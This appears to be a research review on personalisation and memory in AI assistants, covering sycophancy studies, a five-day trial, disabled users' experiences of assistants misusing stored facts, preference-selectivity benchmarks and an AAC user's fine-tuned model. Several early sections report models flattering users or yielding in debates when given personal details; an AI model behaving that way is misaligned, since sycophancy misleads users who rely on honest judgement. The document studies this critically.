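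Kelley and Riedl explain this by the model's role. An adviser can use personal information to offer a different diagnosis, whereas a debating partner is more inclined to avoid conflict. This is plausible, but the advice questions also allow a simpler explanation. The researchers had cut each question down to its core, so the model knew almost nothing about the user except the description. It may have attributed the problem to whichever personality traits the description contained. The researchers had chosen those traits at random, so the model's challenge to the user could be independent without being helpful.

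Their longer debates show how personal details can put pressure on a model. Over ten rounds, a model given only a description of its opponent did not change sides significantly more often than one without it. The model did change sides significantly more often when the opponent's arguments drew on invented personal experience. Giving way in a debate isn't always sycophantic, since the researchers had assigned the model its position and the opponent may have had the better case.

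Kelley and Riedl's results on moral conflicts seem to contradict those of Jain and colleagues, who took their scenarios from the same Reddit forum. But Kelley and Riedl did not tell the models to use the description. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the two largest increases, for Gemini and Claude, came from profiles that included an instruction to personalise. The students' conversations, which came without that instruction, added only 2 points for Claude and 4 for GPT 4.1 Mini, but 12 for Gemini and 25 for Llama, so the instruction can't explain the whole difference between the studies. The two studies also used different models, and a real student's profile may influence a model differently from a random set of traits.

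### A five-day trial with 992 people

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial, studied how personalisation affects users. The 992 participants talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to an AI with no personal information, one that received summaries of the participant's earlier sessions, or one that received a description based on a long questionnaire the participant had filled in beforehand.

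Participants felt closer to the AI as the days went by, but no more so with the personalised versions. Average closeness was 4.16 without personalisation, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the questionnaire. Participants did notice the personalisation, since they rated both of those versions as clearly more personalised.

After the last session, participants had to find new uses for a household item, with suggestions from the AI, some of which were impossible. People in the personalised groups accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others did. The memory group may have accepted more of the plausible ones, but this result was exploratory, and the researchers did not correct it for the number of comparisons they made.

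On the first day, both personalised groups reported being less willing to follow the AI's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when an AI seems to know them too soon. But the memory version had no memories yet on the first day, so this can't be the whole explanation. Both versions had the same instructions about personalising, which the researchers acknowledge may explain the difference. Willingness to follow advice then rose in all three groups. According to the fitted trends, the questionnaire group had closed about half of its initial gap by the fifth day, and the memory group about a quarter.

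One result is somewhat concerning. The amount of personal information in people's messages rose faster in the memory group than in the group without personalisation, although people did not report sharing more. A product with this effect would gradually collect more personal information in its memory without users realising how much they had disclosed.

### Why the findings are compatible

Jain and colleagues measured what models wrote, while Akbulut and colleagues measured how people felt and what they did. A model can agree with someone more often without that person feeling closer to it. People who reject bad advice about an impossible use for a household item may also still accept a comforting verdict that they did nothing wrong in an argument with a friend, which is much harder to reject.

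The DeepMind trial did not measure sycophancy, so its personalised versions may not have been more agreeable. After a pilot study, the researchers instructed all three versions not to intensify the emotional content of conversations, which may also have limited flattery. When the versions with memory stored a user's opinions, they kept them as part of a summary of the whole session. In MIST, summaries caused far less sycophancy than isolated statements by the user.

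The experiments also gave the models different reasons to agree. MIST gave them a mistaken belief directly relevant to the question, and Jain and colleagues gave them a profile with an instruction to use it. Kelley and Riedl gave them only a list of traits, with no opinion to adopt, so it is unsurprising that the models' tone changed more consistently than their judgments.

Google DeepMind could test the remaining link with data it already has. It could score each of the trial's 4,960 conversations for how often the AI took the participant's side. It could then check whether the memory version did this more over the five days, and whether willingness to follow its advice rose fastest among the people it agreed with most.

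## Disabled users and assistants that remember a disability

For a disabled user, a stored fact often describes an access need, so an assistant that uses it badly may produce an answer the user can't act on. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and what happens when the assistants remember it. Seven were glad not to have to repeat themselves. But some also found that assistants brought up their disability where it wasn't relevant, and five said an assistant had ignored a physical limit.

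### What twelve interviews can show

The researchers recruited participants through disability organisations and online groups, with notices that mentioned everyday use of AI but not disclosure. Five participants were blind or had low vision, six had a physical disability, three were deaf or hard of hearing, and eight reported more than one type of disability. Two participants had cut back on using assistants. The interviews lasted about an hour. Taheri, who conducted them, uses a wheelchair and told participants about her own disability. This probably made them more candid, but when a question wasn't working she sometimes offered an example from her own life, which could have influenced the answers. Two researchers then coded all the transcripts independently and settled their differences by discussion.

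Interviews like these can show that a problem exists and how it comes about, but not how common it is. The 12 participants were not a random sample of disabled users. Several worked in software or assistive technology, most had been disabled since birth or early childhood, and few or none had intellectual disabilities. Even in a random sample of 12, five reports of an ignored limit would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 15 to 72 per cent. A problem that affects one user in 20 would have had only a 46 per cent chance of affecting anyone in a group that size, so the study could easily have missed rare problems. Participants could also report only what they had noticed and remembered.

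### Stating a need instead of a diagnosis

When Taheri asked participants whether they had told an assistant about their disability, six first described an instruction they give it. One blind participant tells the assistant only that they use a screen reader and don't want unnecessary punctuation such as asterisks. Another participant has the assistant put commands in boxes that are easy to copy and paste, because clicking around is tiring. A wheelchair user asks for accessible outings but has never named their condition, because it hasn't seemed necessary. A hard-of-hearing participant had not told assistants about their hearing, since typed conversation already works for them.

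Participants named a diagnosis mainly when asking medical questions, or when they expected it to convey a long list of limits. One participant told an assistant that they had spinal muscular atrophy (SMA), a genetic disease that weakens the muscles, and expected the assistant to infer whether they could stand. Naming the diagnosis saves typing, but it leaves much more room for error than writing "I can't stand", because SMA varies in severity and some people who have it can walk.

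Assistants can also stereotype users when they know their diagnosis. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, had six language models choose between two options in everyday dilemmas, such as whether to join colleagues for drinks after a tiring day. When the user mentioned being autistic, Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining social invitations 74.4 per cent of the time, compared with 15.5 per cent when the user didn't. Most of the models also became more likely to advise against going on a date or confronting someone. All six models are now old, and a forced choice doesn't allow advice that depends on the person, so today's assistants may do better in an ordinary conversation.

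The researchers also interviewed 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about the cautious advice. One appreciated it because they didn't want anyone to push them into burnout. Another was furious that a model had discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out. Some suggested describing the relevant traits instead of naming autism. This wouldn't stop a model from making assumptions, because stating a trait such as introversion also changed the advice, but the user would choose which traits to mention.

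But users don't fully control what an assistant learns about them. One participant in Taheri and colleagues' study makes media about blindness and uses ChatGPT to process the transcripts. The participant doesn't remember telling ChatGPT that they are blind, but thinks it inferred this from the material.

### The relief of not having to repeat it

Other people may notice a disability or ask about it, but participants found that assistants never ask, so users have to think of each need and type it in. With memory, they only have to do this once. The wheelchair user who wanted accessible outings was pleasantly surprised when ChatGPT suggested some in a later conversation without a reminder. A blind participant whose free version of ChatGPT kept forgetting that they couldn't see didn't want to keep reminding it and was about to pay for a subscription.

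Taheri and colleagues argue that for people who type slowly, memory is an accessibility feature, not just a convenience. If a company weakens memory to protect privacy, these users have to put in more effort. Two participants chose to accept that extra effort. One uses ChatGPT without an account so that it can't build a profile of them, and the other repeats their instructions in every new session.

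### Four ways to misuse a stored fact

An assistant can apply a remembered fact about a user where it doesn't fit. One participant, who uses a power wheelchair, had told an assistant that caregivers prepare things for them in the morning. Whenever the assistant suggests a glass of water before bed, it adds that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver is there. The participant has given up correcting it. Another participant, who was planning a trip, found that every later answer recommended the same wheelchair-taxi company.

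An assistant can also attribute other people's details to the user. One participant, who does research for clients, found that an assistant had started to treat the clients' details as the participant's own, and listed the participant as working for organisations they had never worked for.

An assistant can carry information between uses that a person has tried to keep separate. The participant with the bottle cap had set up separate Gemini personas for nutrition and mental health. When they asked in an ordinary chat where to have dinner with a friend, Gemini responded that the suggestion didn't fit their diet.

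Taheri and colleagues call all three of these "drift", meaning that information moves into the wrong context. "Leakage across contexts" is a clearer name for most of it, because the assistant's information about the user was still current. The participant still had caregivers and followed the diet.

Finally, an assistant can ignore a limit it has on record. The participant with SMA, who can't stand, had named their condition before asking about a medication, but the assistant still warned them not to stand up too quickly. Another participant told an assistant that they felt unwell, and it suggested they get up and take a walk, although they had already discussed their muscular dystrophy with it. An assistant gave a third participant, who has a spinal cord injury, exercises that involved using their wrists.

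Deleting the warning about standing might also have been wrong. A drug that makes people dizzy when they stand can also make them dizzy when they sit up from lying down, which may well matter to someone who can't stand. A good answer would have adapted the warning to the person.

### Why turning personalisation up or down cannot fix both

The bottle cap and the warning about standing are opposite errors. The assistant used a fact it should have ignored in one case and failed to use a fact it needed in the other.

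Suppose an assistant scores each stored fact from 0 to 1 for how well it matches the conversation, and uses every fact that scores above a threshold. To take invented scores, the instruction about the bottle cap might get 0.8 whenever the answer mentions water, while the diagnosis of SMA might get only 0.3 for a question about a drug, because the two have few words in common. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant wrongly uses the instruction and leaves out the diagnosis. At 0.2 it uses both, and at 0.9 it uses neither. No threshold lets in the diagnosis and keeps out the instruction, because the diagnosis has the lower score. A real assistant may also have the diagnosis in its input and still fail to apply it to the question. More personalisation in general would not solve that problem either.

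Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, tested whether models can be selective. Ten models wrote messages to formal recipients, such as a tax official, for simulated users with stored preferences such as bold text or a humorous tone. Human annotators had decided which preferences suited each message. The table shows how often four of the models applied preferences that did and didn't suit the message, first with an ordinary prompt and then with an instruction to be selective:

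| Model | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable preferences applied |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% → 85% | 86% → 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88% → 85% | 61% → 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% → 85% | 53% → 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% → 87% | 41% → 22% |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that models raise or lower their use of all preferences together. Mistral 7B fits that conclusion. It applied 50 per cent of the suitable preferences and 38 per cent of the unsuitable ones, both the lowest rates among the ten models. But these four applied suitable preferences about equally often and differed greatly on unsuitable ones, and the instruction reduced the unsuitable uses far more than the suitable ones. Models can evidently learn to be more selective, at least in cases as clear as a joke in a letter about taxes. The researchers had left out borderline cases.

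Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, used harder cases. They had GPT-5.5 write pairs of situations in which the user's preference and request stay the same, but the preference should guide the answer in only one of the two. They kept the 1,227 pairs that passed their checks, and measure

selectivity = use when the preference fits − use when it does not

An assistant that always uses the preference scores zero, and so does one that never uses it.

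In one pair of situations, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. When the user had plenty of credit on a wristband, Claude Opus 5 sensibly recommended the hand-poured coffee. When the user had only enough credit for the self-service urn, it told them to skip the urn and go to another shop later. Across eight recent models, 71 to 92 per cent of the pairs of written answers used the preference in both situations, and only 4 to 18 per cent got both right. A stricter instruction raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 18 to 27 per cent. These rates may somewhat understate the models' performance, because the researchers excluded answers that covered both possibilities, such as one drink if the user is alone and another if they have company. Such answers can be sensible in real life.

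None of this work tested access needs, and the right behaviour for a preference can be wrong for an access need. Someone short of money should probably drink the cheaper coffee, but a wheelchair user who is short of time still can't get into a restaurant with steps. Training an assistant to set preferences aside when circumstances are difficult could therefore make it neglect access needs more often, unless its memory records which are preferences and which are access needs.

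### Contextual integrity and the participants' two tests

Taheri and colleagues analyse the interviews using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Nissenbaum proposed in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places. The theory treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information rather than as secrecy. A tenant who gives a landlord their financial details loses no privacy, because people expect landlords to ask for them. A friend who passes on details of someone's troubled marriage violates that person's privacy, even if the friend learned them legitimately.

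In a later restatement, Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow by five features. The last is the transmission principle, which means the conditions under which the information may move. Comparing the features before and after a change shows what the change did, as in the example of the diet:

| Feature | Planning meals | Choosing a restaurant |
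|---|---|---|
| Subject | The user | The user |
| Sender | The user | The assistant's memory |
| Recipient | The nutrition persona | An ordinary chat |
| Type of information | Diet | Diet |
| Transmission principle | For planning meals | For any conversation |

The information itself is the same in both columns, so a rule about which facts are sensitive would miss the problem.

The theory also helps explain why participants disagreed about how much to tell an assistant. Six said they told assistants things more freely, or with less effort, than they told people. One would rather tell an assistant than a taxi driver that they are blind, because drivers had cancelled rides after hearing it. Three others thought mainly of the company that stores the conversation, and disclosed less than they would to a person they trusted. The researchers think both groups applied similar standards to different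 recipients. Two of the three cautious participants were also among the lightest users, so inexperience may partly explain their caution.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, complain that research on language models often uses contextual integrity without its fundamental tenets. Taheri and colleagues address this by asking a particular group of people what they consider appropriate, but contextual integrity covers only some of the failures they found. When Taheri's own assistant inserted her typing speed into unrelated emails, it risked telling the recipients something they had no reason to know, which is a clear breach. The reminder about the bottle cap revealed nothing new to anyone. The warning about standing came from using the information too little, a problem that a theory of inappropriate flows barely addresses.

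Participants had their own criteria for when an assistant should bring up something they had told it. Two wanted the information to be relevant to the current request, and one of them also wanted the assistant to say where the information came from and why it was using it.

An assistant that checked for relevance would leave the taxi company out of answers unrelated to transport. But relevance to the topic is not enough, since a diet is relevant to any dinner. In PairPref, a classifier given only the preference and the request predicted that the preference applied in both situations in 99.4 per cent of the pairs. The assistant also has to consider circumstances such as who is eating or whether a caregiver is in the room.

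Provenance makes a mistake easier to correct, though it doesn't prevent it. If an assistant said "because you work for this organisation", the participant who researches for clients could see at once what had gone wrong. ChatGPT partly does this by listing sources below an answer.

Neither test would catch the warning about standing, because the assistant hadn't mentioned any stored fact for the user to judge. For such cases, Taheri and colleagues suggest that the assistant check each recommendation against the user's stated limits before giving it. This would be easier if the assistant had stored "I can't stand" rather than "I have SMA".

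### When users cannot check the answer

A participant who can't stand will notice that advice about standing is wrong. Many other errors are harder to detect, especially for blind users. Five of the 12 participants check important output before relying on it, most often by asking a sighted person. One sends documents to their daughter and asks whether they look all right.

In *Position*, Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026) apply this difficulty to assistive agents, which are assistants that can plan and carry out several steps by themselves. Developers usually assume that users can spot an agent's mistakes and try again, but a blind person may be unable to tell that an agent has misread the dose on a medicine label or described a blocked pavement as clear. These mistakes can cause serious harm. Hu and colleagues therefore want developers to treat accessibility alignment as a goal of its own, which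 means fitting an agent's aims, behaviour and evaluation to the abilities and constraints of blind and low-vision people. For a medicine label, they would measure how accurately the agent reads critical details such as the dose, and whether it declines to answer when the photo is unclear, instead of the share of all characters it reads correctly.

They support this with 778 tasks from 417 publications, including 293 tasks that involve reading and 253 that involve moving around safely. These counts reflect what researchers have worked on, not how often agents fail, so the case depends mainly on the reasoning about undetected errors.

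That reasoning is sound, but it doesn't follow that an agent should always be more cautious. Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, m the chance that the user misses the error, L the loss if they do, and c the cost of asking the user for more information. If asking always prevents the error, it is worthwhile when

p × m × L > c

Suppose 2 per cent of answers are wrong and a missed error wastes 100 minutes. A sighted user who misses one error in ten loses an average of 0.2 minutes per answer, while a blind user who misses nine in ten loses 1.8. Asking for a new photo that takes one minute would help the blind user and only annoy the sighted one, so an agent that is best for the average user can be wrong for both.

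But asking may also take more of a blind user's time. If they need three minutes to aim the camera at a label they can't see, the new photo is no longer worth taking at these stakes, though it still would be for a dangerous dose, where L is far larger. Hu and colleagues recognise this burden and count unnecessary questions and long-winded answers as failures too. They also say that agents should minimise worst-case risk, which goes too far if developers take it literally, because the safest agent would decline every request. Their argument better supports measuring the harm from undetected errors separately for different groups of users.

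One objection is that better general models will solve much of the problem. One blind interview participant now feels less need to mention being blind when asking an assistant to identify a jar. If the error rate in the example fell from 2 to 0.2 per cent, the blind user's expected loss would fall to 0.18 minutes, and even a question that took one minute would not be worth asking. Hu and colleagues reply that a more capable agent may also be more confident and act more independently, which makes its remaining errors harder to notice. This matters most where a single missed error could injure someone.

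Extra warnings also have drawbacks. The participant with the bottle cap now scrolls past the last line of every answer, so they could easily miss a serious warning there. Someone who uses a screen reader may have to listen to a repeated warning before reaching the part they need.

An assistant can avoid some questions by finding the answer itself. *From Struggle to Success* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes AskEase, an assistant that helps blind people use unfamiliar software. AskEase captures the screen and can check a record of the screen reader's recent speech, so the user doesn't have to describe the problem in detail. It then gives short steps for the keyboard. Its developers instructed it to admit uncertainty and to ask questions only when a request is ambiguous. Twelve blind participants completed an average of 1.5 out of two tasks with AskEase and 0.5 with their usual tools,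 and they reported less effort and frustration with AskEase. The experiment didn't separately test the rule about when to ask questions, so the improvement may come mostly from the better context and clearer steps. Capturing the screen also gives the assistant more private information, which is another of the risks Hu and colleagues list.

### The controls participants wanted and declined

Memory controls also take effort to use, and some participants already do much of this work manually. The participant with the bottle cap uses separate assistants for business and personal life, because they find it easier to teach an assistant something new than to separate two subjects it has mixed up. The participant who researches for clients regularly asks each assistant what it has stored about them, finds about 90 per cent of it right and corrects the rest.

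Taheri suggested several possible controls during the interviews. The table combines the reactions to these with what participants said about control more generally:

| Control | Participants who discussed it | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding for each message whether the assistant should remember it | 8 | Four declined it |
| Separate personas or sessions with their own memory | 6 | Mixed |
| Limits on who can reach stored information and how long it lasts | 3 | All wanted some form of limit |
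| A visible record of what the assistant stores and uses | 5 | All positive |

The main objection to deciding message by message was that users can't know in advance when a fact will matter. The participant whose diet had come up over dinner said, "Can you define when those occur? I can't define that." They could say, as a rule for a whole context, that their business assistant never needs to know about their diet. Others said they wouldn't notice the control, were happy with things as they are, or didn't want an assistant to remember them at all.

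Participants also disagreed about what to limit. One blind participant wanted the assistant to remember everything, as long as nobody else could get into the account. Another wanted it to forget a project once the work was finished. A third said they might share more if they could see what the assistant would save. Two preferred to leave more of the judgement to the model. Participants were mostly reacting to ideas, and might feel differently after using a working version for a month.

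The participant with SMA was tired of warnings about losing their disability benefits, a risk they already knew about, and wanted a setting to tell the assistant that they were an expert and didn't need these warnings. Taheri and colleagues think the setting should cover only a condition the user names, because a general one could also hide warnings the user needs.

One participant, who has multiple sclerosis and an anxiety disorder, said more control would help only if AI were less prejudiced against disabled people. They had asked ChatGPT which jobs would suit their access needs, and the answer was, in effect, to get better at taking criticism. A writing assistant later suggested changing "with" multiple sclerosis to "despite having" it in their author biography. Both assistants had the relevant information and used it, so no memory setting would have helped.

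## A model trained on the conversations of one man who types to speak

An assistant adapted to its user can save slow typists a lot of effort, especially those who type everything they say. Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) means the methods and devices people use to supplement or replace speech, from picture boards to apps that display typed text or read it aloud. AAC users typically produce 12 to 18 words a minute, while speech runs at 125 to 185. A ten-word sentence takes 40 seconds at 15 words a minute and four seconds at 150. Having to correct a poor suggestion makes the listener wait even longer.

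For *I, Robot?*, Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the conversations of one AAC user, the lead author Tobias Weinberg. A neuro-motor disease has affected his speech since he was a teenager. He usually types in large letters on his phone and shows people the screen, so that his face can supply the expression a synthetic voice lacks. The study is an autoethnography, in which Weinberg examines his own experience through diaries and the app's records.

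### Seven months of logging

From November 2024 to May 2025, Weinberg typed what he wanted to say in face-to-face conversations into an app modelled on the iPhone's Notes app, which he had used before. The app stored only his side of each conversation. It collected 19,764 messages that averaged 8.5 words, though one update at a lab meeting was 377 words long.

He found it hard to mark where one conversation ended and the next began. In one evening at a bar, he might discuss the chords he was playing, ask about the health of a friend's father and debate philosophy with someone else. Marking each change distracted him from the people he was with, so he grouped messages by day.

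Logging also changed what he said. In the first two weeks, he noticed that he was avoiding swear words, dark jokes and gossip with the doorman, without having decided to. Once he went back to the Notes app to complain about a neighbour, because he didn't want a record of it.

This self-censorship distorts the data. The complaint about the neighbour is missing, so the model can't learn from it. A remark that he softened is worse, because it enters the data as an example of how he naturally talks. Logging for more months would not correct either problem if he kept censoring himself. The researchers could not count the jokes he chose not to type. They later removed 269 messages, or 1.4 per cent, with an automatic filter for offensive language.

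Weinberg didn't mind the model not learning some of this, because he didn't trust it to swear at the right moment and preferred to do that himself. This is reasonable for someone who types fairly quickly, but text-based AAC can be much slower. *It's Complicated* (2026) gives the example of two words a minute. At that speed, an eight-word joke that the model never suggests takes four minutes to type.

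*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a brain implant that turns a paralysed man's attempted speech into text. He can switch on a "privacy mode" when he doesn't want the system to record data. A similar mode would have let Weinberg complain about his neighbour without changing apps, but the model still wouldn't have learned how he complains.

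### Turning messages into training examples

To teach the model to finish his sentences, the researchers split each message after every word except the last. "Hello, how are you?" became three examples:

| What the model receives | What it learns to add |
|---|---|
| hello, | how are you? |
| hello, how | are you? |
| hello, how are | you? |

A message of N words gives N − 1 examples. Its second word appears in one completion, its third in two, and its last in N − 1, so the total number of words to predict is

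1 + 2 + … + (N − 1) = N(N − 1)/2

That is 36 words for a nine-word message and 70,876 for the 377-word lab update. If the update was in the training set, it supplied as many words to predict as almost 2,000 nine-word messages would. This may help explain why the model later described Weinberg's research so well.

The researchers tried several models, and Weinberg chose GPT-4.1-mini because its completions of openings such as "my research is" sounded most like him. It could also handle his mixture of English and Spanish. Fine-tuning it cost about $120 and required uploading the messages to OpenAI's servers, which Chakravorty avoided by training adapters on a laptop.

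### What the loss and accuracy figures mean

The researchers trained the model on 80 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest, the validation set.

| Measure | Training data | Validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.087 | 4.889 |
| Accuracy | 81.2% | 40.3% |

Loss measures how much probability the model gave to the tokens that Weinberg really used:

loss = −(1/n) × ( ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ )

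Here p₁ is the probability of the first correct token, and so on. Raising e to the power of minus the loss gives the geometric mean of these probabilities, a measure of the typical probability. The mean is 34 per cent for the training data and 0.75 per cent for the validation data, which is 45 times lower.

Such a gap is a sign of overfitting, in which a model learns details specific to its training examples as well as patterns that carry over to new text. Weinberg and colleagues overfitted the model deliberately to capture the man's way of talking. They went through the training data only once, but the way they split messages repeated the endings many times in that pass.

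Accuracy is the share of tokens for which the model's first guess was right. A near miss and a confident mistake lower accuracy equally, but the confident mistake raises the loss far more. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 90 per cent in one place and 0.01 per cent in another, its accuracy is 50 per cent, but its average loss is 4.66. The validation figures suggest that the model made many confident mistakes.

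An accuracy of 40.3 per cent does not mean that 40.3 per cent of suggestions were right. The test gives the model the correct text up to each token, whereas a real suggestion has to build on the model's own guesses. OpenAI's figure may also be inflated. According to experiments in *openai finetuning metrics what is going on with the loss*, a post on the forum LessWrong, it counts two hidden tokens that are easy to predict. If the model always gets those right, and its accuracy on the n visible tokens is a, then

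reported accuracy = (n × a + 2) / (n + 2)

If a completion has five visible tokens, a reported accuracy of 40.3 per cent would mean that the model got only about 16 per cent of them right. The true correction may be smaller, because the experiments used one-word answers. One of the hidden tokens probably marks the end of the reply, which is harder to predict in a conversational message than in a one-word answer.

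In another respect, the test is too strict. It counts "film" as wrong if Weinberg wrote "movie", although he might have accepted either. The figures are good evidence of overfitting but a poor guide to how useful the suggestions were.

### Where the suggestions helped

Weinberg used the model from June to August 2025 and wrote 35 diary entries. Whenever he pressed the space bar after a word, the app requested a continuation and showed it as faint text after the cursor. He could accept it by tapping or dismiss it by continuing to type.

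The model explained his research well. During a visit to a technology company's lab, he accepted nine suggestions in full, which supplied 74 words. On the subway with a new acquaintance, he waited for the next station so that his phone could reconnect and the model could describe his work for him.

The model also switched languages when he did. When he told a Venezuelan acquaintance about his research in a mixture of Spanish and English, he typed only eight of the message's 25 words. When he talked with old classmates, it suggested Argentine slang such as "che boludo", though it supplied only 1.7 per cent of his words that day. It matched his casual tone as well. When he began to explain what a knish is, it described one as "basically a pastry" filled with "stuff like potatoes".

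Some of this may have had little to do with his data. The model also suggested "doradito", an Argentine term for a nicely browned pizza crust. The word did not appear in the training messages, so it must already have been in GPT-4.1-mini's vocabulary, and that model could probably have explained a knish too. The researchers did not test the original model in daily use. If the app had switched between the two models on random days without telling Weinberg, he could have learned how much the seven months of logging contributed.

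### Where they got in the way

While Weinberg was helping a friend debug code, the model kept suggesting irrelevant steps. He rejected 738 suggestions and accepted two, which together supplied five words. At an airport, where he was late and needed to ask for things like the priority line, he rejected all 130 suggestions.

These counts make the failures look worse than they were, because the app offered a suggestion after nearly every word. The 130 suggestions at the airport came while he typed 134 words. In the debugging session, he accepted a suggestion in two of 68 messages, or 2.9 per cent. Over the three months he did so in 153 of 6,564, or 2.3 per cent, so by this measure debugging was no worse than usual. But the interruptions bothered him more when he was in a hurry or needed exact wording.

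The suggestions were poor partly because the model received only the message he was typing, without the other person's words or his own previous messages. The researchers left out the history because they couldn't reliably tell where conversations began. They could still have included his last few messages. In a debugging session these would have shown the topic, although at the bar they might have come from a different conversation.

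### How much he used it

Weinberg accepted at least part of a suggestion in 153 messages, and in 114 of those he took every word of the suggestions he accepted. Weinberg and colleagues see this as a sign that the model's output closely matched what he meant to say. But the calculation leaves out the suggestions he ignored, so it shows only that when he liked the start of a suggestion, he usually liked the rest.

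Accepting a suggestion also doesn't prove that the model predicted what he meant to say. He was once describing another study when the model added "and later analyzed the themes in the responses". He hadn't planned to say this, but he accepted it because it was accurate and helpful.

He accepted an average of 7.5 words in each of the 153 messages, about 1,150 words in total. If his messages were as long as those he logged earlier, that was about 2 per cent of everything he typed.

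His speed averaged 41.7 words a minute with suggestions and 31.4 without them. But his speeds with suggestions varied widely, with a standard deviation of 70.8 words a minute. If the 41.7 average comes from the 153 messages, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 22 words a minute. He also chose when to accept suggestions, and may have done so mostly on familiar topics, where he would have typed faster anyway.

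Without the model, Weinberg would have needed about 37 minutes to type the 1,150 words. That is a small saving over three months, even before subtracting the time he spent reading suggestions. Someone who types two words a minute would need more than nine and a half hours. A model that is barely worth having for Weinberg could therefore be very valuable to a slower typist, if its suggestions were as good and that person could read and accept them easily.

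### Accepting part of a suggestion

Weinberg could tap any word in a suggestion to accept the text up to that point. He most often accepted a single word, although he once accepted 55.

A simple calculation shows why this is useful. Suppose a suggestion has eight words, and each word has a 70 per cent chance of suiting the user if all the words before it did. The whole suggestion is right only 0.7⁸, or 5.8 per cent, of the time. If the user must accept all of it or nothing, it supplies an average of 8 × 0.058 = 0.46 usable words. If the user can stop at any word, the average is

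0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7⁸ = 2.2 words

The app can therefore offer long suggestions without making the user choose between speed and exact wording. A user who can only accept whole sentences may settle for one that is nearly right because correcting it is too much work.

On average, Weinberg rated his sense of control over how the app represented his voice at 3.94 out of 5, and the helpfulness of its suggestions at 3.61. Being able to accept part of a suggestion probably contributed to his sense of control, but he also typed about 98 per cent of the words himself. The rating can't show whether someone who relied on the model for half of every conversation would feel equally in control.

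### Private details on a visible screen

When Weinberg started to tell someone his family history, the model completed it with accurate details that he had mentioned only once or twice during the logging. He was impressed but also found it invasive. The training method may have made such recall more likely, because a detail at the end of a 20-word message would appear in 19 training examples. That could be enough for the model to memorise something he had said only once.

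The model also generated text about his religious background when he was introducing himself in an academic setting and when he was chatting with a labmate about the weekend. This breached contextual integrity, since he had shared the information with other people in other settings. The model had no information about who he was talking to, so it couldn't adjust to them.

Partial acceptance does not prevent this kind of leakage, because people often read Weinberg's screen while he types and could see a private detail before he could reject it. Some mistook the suggestions for his own words. One friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." He could hide the screen until he finished, but then people couldn't read along, and the conversation would slow down again.

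### A user who was also the designer

Weinberg helped to design the app, chose the model by how it sounded to him and rewrote its instructions when they didn't suit him. He found that adding his name to the instructions made the model's introductions more accurate. He also kept the diary and analysed it with a second researcher. Few users could adapt a system to themselves so closely, so another person might have had a worse experience with the same technology. His stake in the project could have biased his ratings, although he reports its failures in detail.

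He differs from many AAC users in other ways. He types on an ordinary phone keyboard, at about twice the usual AAC speed, and can easily read a suggestion and decide whether it fits. The researchers limit their conclusions to literate users without cognitive impairments and did not measure how tiring it was to check the suggestions.

For some questions, though, his double role was an advantage. He knew about the jokes he held back, which an outside observer counting his swear words would have missed. He could also tell when a fluent suggestion was leading him away from what he had meant to say.

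OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 mini and its fine-tuned versions, including this one, on 14 January 2027. From 6 January, existing customers will no longer be able to start new fine-tuning jobs. Weinberg still has the messages and could train another company's model or an open one. But a person who depends on such a model to speak would need a replacement ready before the old one is shut down.

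### Setting the level of closeness by hand

*SocializeChat* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach to private details. Its communication aid uses memories the user writes down, rather than training on the user's messages. The user also assigns each conversation partner one of three levels of closeness. When the partner speaks, the system transcribes the words, looks up three relevant memories and has GPT-4 suggest replies with different amounts of detail. In reply to an invitation to a park, the most distant suggestion mentions only that the user likes parks, while the most intimate one mentions visits to a temple there.

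The user therefore tells SocializeChat how close the conversation partner is, which is information Weinberg's model did not have. The instructions for the most distant level forbid any details from the user's memories, which should keep the user's religious background out of a reply to a stranger. But the label describes only the partner, so it doesn't account for other people who may be present, such as a colleague standing next to a close friend.

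Sixteen older Mandarin speakers with speech impairments each tried the system in a conversation of about 15 minutes. Eleven said the suggestions mostly or perfectly matched what they wanted to say, and two reported a mismatch. The conditions were favourable because researchers helped the participants write detailed memories, and the conversations began from those memories. Only three of the 16 were completely unable to speak, and most gave their feedback through a supporter who paraphrased it. The researchers didn't compare the system with the participants' usual ways of communicating.

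SocializeChat can steer a conversation too. In the park example, all the suggested replies accept the invitation. A user who wants to decline can press "Disagree" to get new suggestions or type a reply on the on-screen keyboard, but both take more effort than picking a suggested one. A tired user might accept an invitation to avoid that effort, and a 15-minute trial would be unlikely to show whether that becomes a habit.

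## Captioning and gesture recognition for unusual speech and movement

Weinberg types because few people can understand his speech. Many others with impaired speech would rather talk, and a speech recogniser could turn their words into captions or a clearer synthetic voice. But developers train recognisers mostly on typical speech, so the software often fails these users from the first sentence. Poor fit is easier to measure in speech recognition than in a written summary, because the only right answer is the words the person said.

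### Word error rate

The standard measure is the edit distance that PRELUDE used, counted in words and divided by the number of words spoken:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

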